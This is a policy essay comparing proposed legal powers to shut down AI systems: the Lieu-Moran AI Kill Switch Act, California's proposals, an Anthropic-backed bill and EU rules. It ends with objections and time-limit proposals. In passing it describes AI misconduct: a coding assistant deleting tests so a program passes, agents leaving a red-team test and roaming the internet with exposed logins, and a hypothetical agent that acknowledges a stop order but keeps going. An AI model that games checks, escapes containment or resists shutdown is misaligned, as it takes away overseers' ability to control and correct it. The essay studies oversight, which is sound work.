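Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower in one way, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, so a frightening test result would not be enough. But it is also broader, because the incident need not have hurt anyone. It is enough that a system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down, hid a capability from a monitoring mechanism, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

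An unintended goal could be trivial. A coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests, and engineers can usually correct this sort of fault without the government's help. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, which in this case should mean that the Secretary does nothing, but it leaves that to the Secretary's judgement.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could answer that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers, but it would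 be better to settle the point in the bill's text. The revenue condition leaves another gap, since a laboratory could build an extremely dangerous system, sell nothing, and remain outside the law.

California law already defines catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the Anthropic-backed bill uses much the same figures. The two proposals therefore set a similar threshold for disaster, but they differ on who should judge that one is coming and whether a court must agree first. The California proposal would also let officials act on a serious risk of loss of control without a forecast of casualties.

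### Who decides, and who can reverse the decision

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need them to agree, so one vote is enough to issue an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused.

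US aviation law sets the same deadlines. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must rule on the challenge within five days and can put the suspension on hold. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the company would instead petition the official who had just ruled against it. Sending the petition to an independent panel would take no longer and would provide a real check on that official's decision.

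The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives this right only to that company, so a customer in Legion LegalTech's position would have to find another legal route. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This keeps dangerous technical details secret but makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether an order was a false alarm.

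California's officials could act just as quickly, but under tighter rules. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. After every shutdown, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its guidance. The office also advised on the recommendations, so if it had helped to make the shutdown decision, an outside investigator would be more convincing.

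The Anthropic-backed bill involves the most people. An evaluator must report the risk, the Commerce Department must bring the case and a judge must agree. If each were as reliable as the judges in the earlier voting model and made independent errors, this process would halt 0.4 per cent of harmless systems but only about 60 per cent of real threats. The real figures would differ, partly because the judge would see evidence that the other two had already selected. Still, requiring three separate approvals benefits a company that wants to avoid false alarms.

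The laboratory could also pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. This is hard to guarantee. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

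In Europe, the Commission investigates and decides. Its AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. The office may then negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can legally bind the developer to any promises it makes. A developer can challenge a restriction before the EU's courts, but the restriction normally stays in force during the case.

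### Competing authorities

The Anthropic-backed bill would prevent any other American department, agency or officer from ordering a company to stop releasing a model. This seems to conflict with Homeland Security's power under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the bill covers state officials, it would also rule out California's shutdown power. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want one decider, because if several governments can each stop a harmless model, it is more likely that one of them will (the unilateralist's curse). But if only one department can start a case, a threat could go unstopped because that department misjudged it or was reluctant to act.

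Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), raises the same issue. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and deals mainly with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. This might have left California able to order shutdowns but without the reports and audits it needs to use that power well.

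Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that federal rules would now set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. On the same day, three other members of the House outlined a SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that it would include a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, proposing a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. With a ban like this, lawmakers make the main decision beforehand, though someone would still have to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent.

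Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its current term ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, and their party will control both chambers in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for some of these ideas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

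California may act first. Legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### What the White House can compel

In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of their systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord gives no official the power to stop a model, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment more than punishment. If a company falsely advertised that it was following the accord, regulators might be able to treat this as deceiving its customers, but that would not shut down its AI systems.

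In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create such a body to coordinate departments and give advice, but cannot give it powers over private companies that the executive doesn't have by law. The force could urge the Commerce Department to send another letter like the one in June. It could not issue a binding shutdown order merely because it thought a model was dangerous. If Lieu and Moran's bill passed, Clayton would be one of the two officials the Secretary had to consult, but he would not have a veto.

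### A Friday night under each scheme

Suppose a company in San Francisco sells an AI agent to thousands of businesses in the United States and Europe. At nine on a Friday night, a freight firm in Ohio tells the agent to stop rerouting its lorries. The agent acknowledges the instruction but carries on. By ten, the company's engineers have found the same problem in forty other customers' accounts, and the usual commands to end the sessions have failed. The engineers do not know whether this is an ordinary software fault or something worse. No one has been hurt, but a group of hospitals uses the same model to arrange nurses' shifts.

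The company could cut off all its customers at once without anyone's permission, but its managers would rather spend the night looking for a fix. The next step depends on which scheme applies.

The agent has interfered with an instruction to shut it down, which probably meets the trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act. But the company has 15 days to report the incident, so Homeland Security may not know about it. If an engineer calls CISA at ten, the Secretary could consult the other two officials and issue an order by midnight. The company would have until midnight on Sunday to ask for reconsideration, and if it waited until the last minute, it might not get an answer until the end of the following Friday. If the cause was a software fault, the hospitals could lose their scheduling system for a week before anyone outside the executive branch had examined the evidence. The company's lawyers could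 ask the appeals court to step in sooner, and the Secretary could limit the damage by suspending only the agents.

California would expect the company to contain the problem itself. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, explains that the state would intervene only in exceptional cases where the company failed or refused to act. Officials would therefore have to decide whether managers still looking for a fix at two in the morning have failed. The company would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk and 48 hours to report other critical incidents, so the state might not hear until Saturday or Sunday night. After that, it could order the agents shut down immediately while leaving the hospitals' scheduling running. The company would probably ask a judge to suspend the order, and might argue that California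 can't decide what happens to lorries in Ohio.

Under the Anthropic-backed bill, the evaluator would first have to conclude that the agent might kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Misrouted lorries are weak evidence of that. An evaluator who reached that conclusion could take until Monday night to report it, and the Commerce Department would then need time to prepare a case, so a judge might not see the evidence before Tuesday. If everyone hurried, a judge could act over the weekend, since federal courts can issue temporary orders in emergencies before hearing both sides. But the bill is mainly about halting a model's release, so the company could argue that it doesn't apply to a product already on sale.

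EU law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it defines these mostly by the harm they cause. A developer whose model had not yet caused harm could reasonably think it had nothing to report. The European Commission would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond before restricting the model, though it can act first and hear the developer afterwards if the matter is urgent enough. A restriction would apply only in the EU, so the model could keep operating elsewhere.

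Only Homeland Security and California could realistically order a shutdown that night, and someone would have to tell either one about the problem first. Reporting deadlines therefore matter as much as who decides. To get a fast response, a legislature could require companies to report within an hour whenever a deployed system fails to obey a shutdown command. This would produce many reports of ordinary faults, but reading an unnecessary report does far less harm than shutting down a hospital's scheduling system.

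An order issued promptly may still take time to carry out. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied cutting the electricity supply to an AI system in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, and found that US authorities could not count on doing this quickly within the law. They argue that current proposals focus on who should decide and pay too little attention to how to carry out the decision. California's recommendations partly address this criticism, because developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and independent experts would test the procedures regularly.

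### Objections to a shutdown power

Klaassen and Frazier warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would hold these powers, what a kill switch would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bills do say who would decide, though they name different people or bodies, and they are less clear about when to act. Bureau of AI complains that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret them under pressure.

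One objection to precise triggers is that nobody can list every dangerous behaviour in advance. They can also come too late. If the law required ten deaths before the government could act, it would miss the chance to prevent them. Legislators could deal with this by requiring more precise triggers for more severe orders. A broad standard such as "serious risk of loss of control" might justify suspending some of a system's functions for two days. A longer suspension or a complete shutdown could require a more specific finding, such as that the system had copied itself or had defeated two separate attempts to stop it.

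Critics also worry about political misuse. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and many AI systems will eventually do something their developers did not intend. A hostile administration could single out one company's faults and overlook another's. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the official with the power to shut systems down would help decide who was subject to that power.

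Supporters can fairly argue that the bill is better than having no law. The June order had no stated standard, whereas an order under the bill would require a finding that a covered incident had occurred, a report to Congress and an opportunity for court review. The argument is less persuasive against a better bill, in which an independent panel would hear appeals and the Secretary would have to publish the standard applied in each case. Political favour can also lead an official to leave a dangerous system running. The bill says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so nobody could make a reluctant Secretary issue one.

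A third worry is that attackers could exploit the switch. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that requiring kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure and weaken America's lead in AI. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill on similar grounds. If power companies and hospitals depended on one model, a criminal who gained control of its shutdown mechanism could disrupt them all at once.

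Under the bill, the Secretary would send an order to the company, and the company's own staff would carry it out. The government could not shut down the system remotely. AI companies already need the ability to shut down their systems, and Anthropic used it in June. The bill therefore adds less risk than the critics suggest, although a forged order might fool a company in a hurry, and a faster shutdown mechanism is also more useful to an intruder. Companies could require two employees to confirm a shutdown, and customers who depend on the system could keep a backup. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether customers could be moved to a backup system or an earlier version.

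Congressman Ted Lieu argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the summer's incidents have already shown what happens without a kill switch. OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins, and he writes that a human who did the same could be charged with a felony. OpenAI missed the threat, but that does not show that Homeland Security would have noticed it sooner.

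Judges can act quickly when they have to, though supporters of fast executive action are right that a normal lawsuit is too slow. President Trump signed his first order restricting travel from several mainly Muslim countries on a Friday in January 2017, and by Saturday night a federal judge in Brooklyn had blocked the government from deporting people who had arrived with valid visas. That judge had to decide whether to keep those people's situation unchanged for a few days. A judge asked to halt an AI would face a harder technical question and might have only the government to explain it.

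US surveillance law suggests a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent before a court approves it, but has to notify a judge at the time and apply for approval within seven days. If AI law worked the same way, an official could stop the AI agent on Friday night, and the order would lapse the following Friday unless a judge had reviewed the evidence and extended it. This would reduce the harm from false alarms without delaying the first response. Somebody outside the executive branch would also examine every order that lasted longer than a week, even if the company preferred to settle with the government, as Anthropic did.

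### Lessons from the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials used emergency powers more widely than they had for decades. Some of those powers came from old laws written with other uses in mind. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions across the country under a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease, which gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples of such measures. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority. By then the ban had affected tenants and landlords for most of a year.

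The CDC had a plausible reason to act, since evicted families might have spread the virus by moving in with relatives, and Congress had been slow to help them. But the agency was using a power over infected goods and buildings to make housing policy, much as the Commerce Department's June order used a power over exports to suspend a service. A law written for AI would give officials clearer authority in a real emergency and help judges recognise abuse.

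Several states decided that their governors had kept emergency powers for too long. In 2021 Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless legislators extended them. That year, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature agrees to extend it. Emergency measures that could previously continue until legislators managed to end them now expire if the legislature does nothing.

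Under the federal National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency declaration every year, and Congress generally needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end one over the president's veto. The emergency that President Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

An order to shut down an AI system needs a much shorter time limit than 21 or 30 days. The June order lasted 18 days, within both states' limits, but a small company can lose its customers in that time. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit, although even a Roman dictator had to give up his powers after six months. California's rule that an order must end when the danger has passed is better, but the officials who issued the order would be the first to judge whether it had. A fixed limit of about a week, which only a court or another independent body could extend, would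 not depend on their judgement.

A time limit could let a harmful system come back into use on the eighth day if the judge could not understand the evidence or the government's lawyers prepared their case badly. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the judge extend an order once, for a few days, while independent experts finished testing the system. They could also let the company restart its less risky services first, so that the nurses had their schedules back while the agents stayed off.
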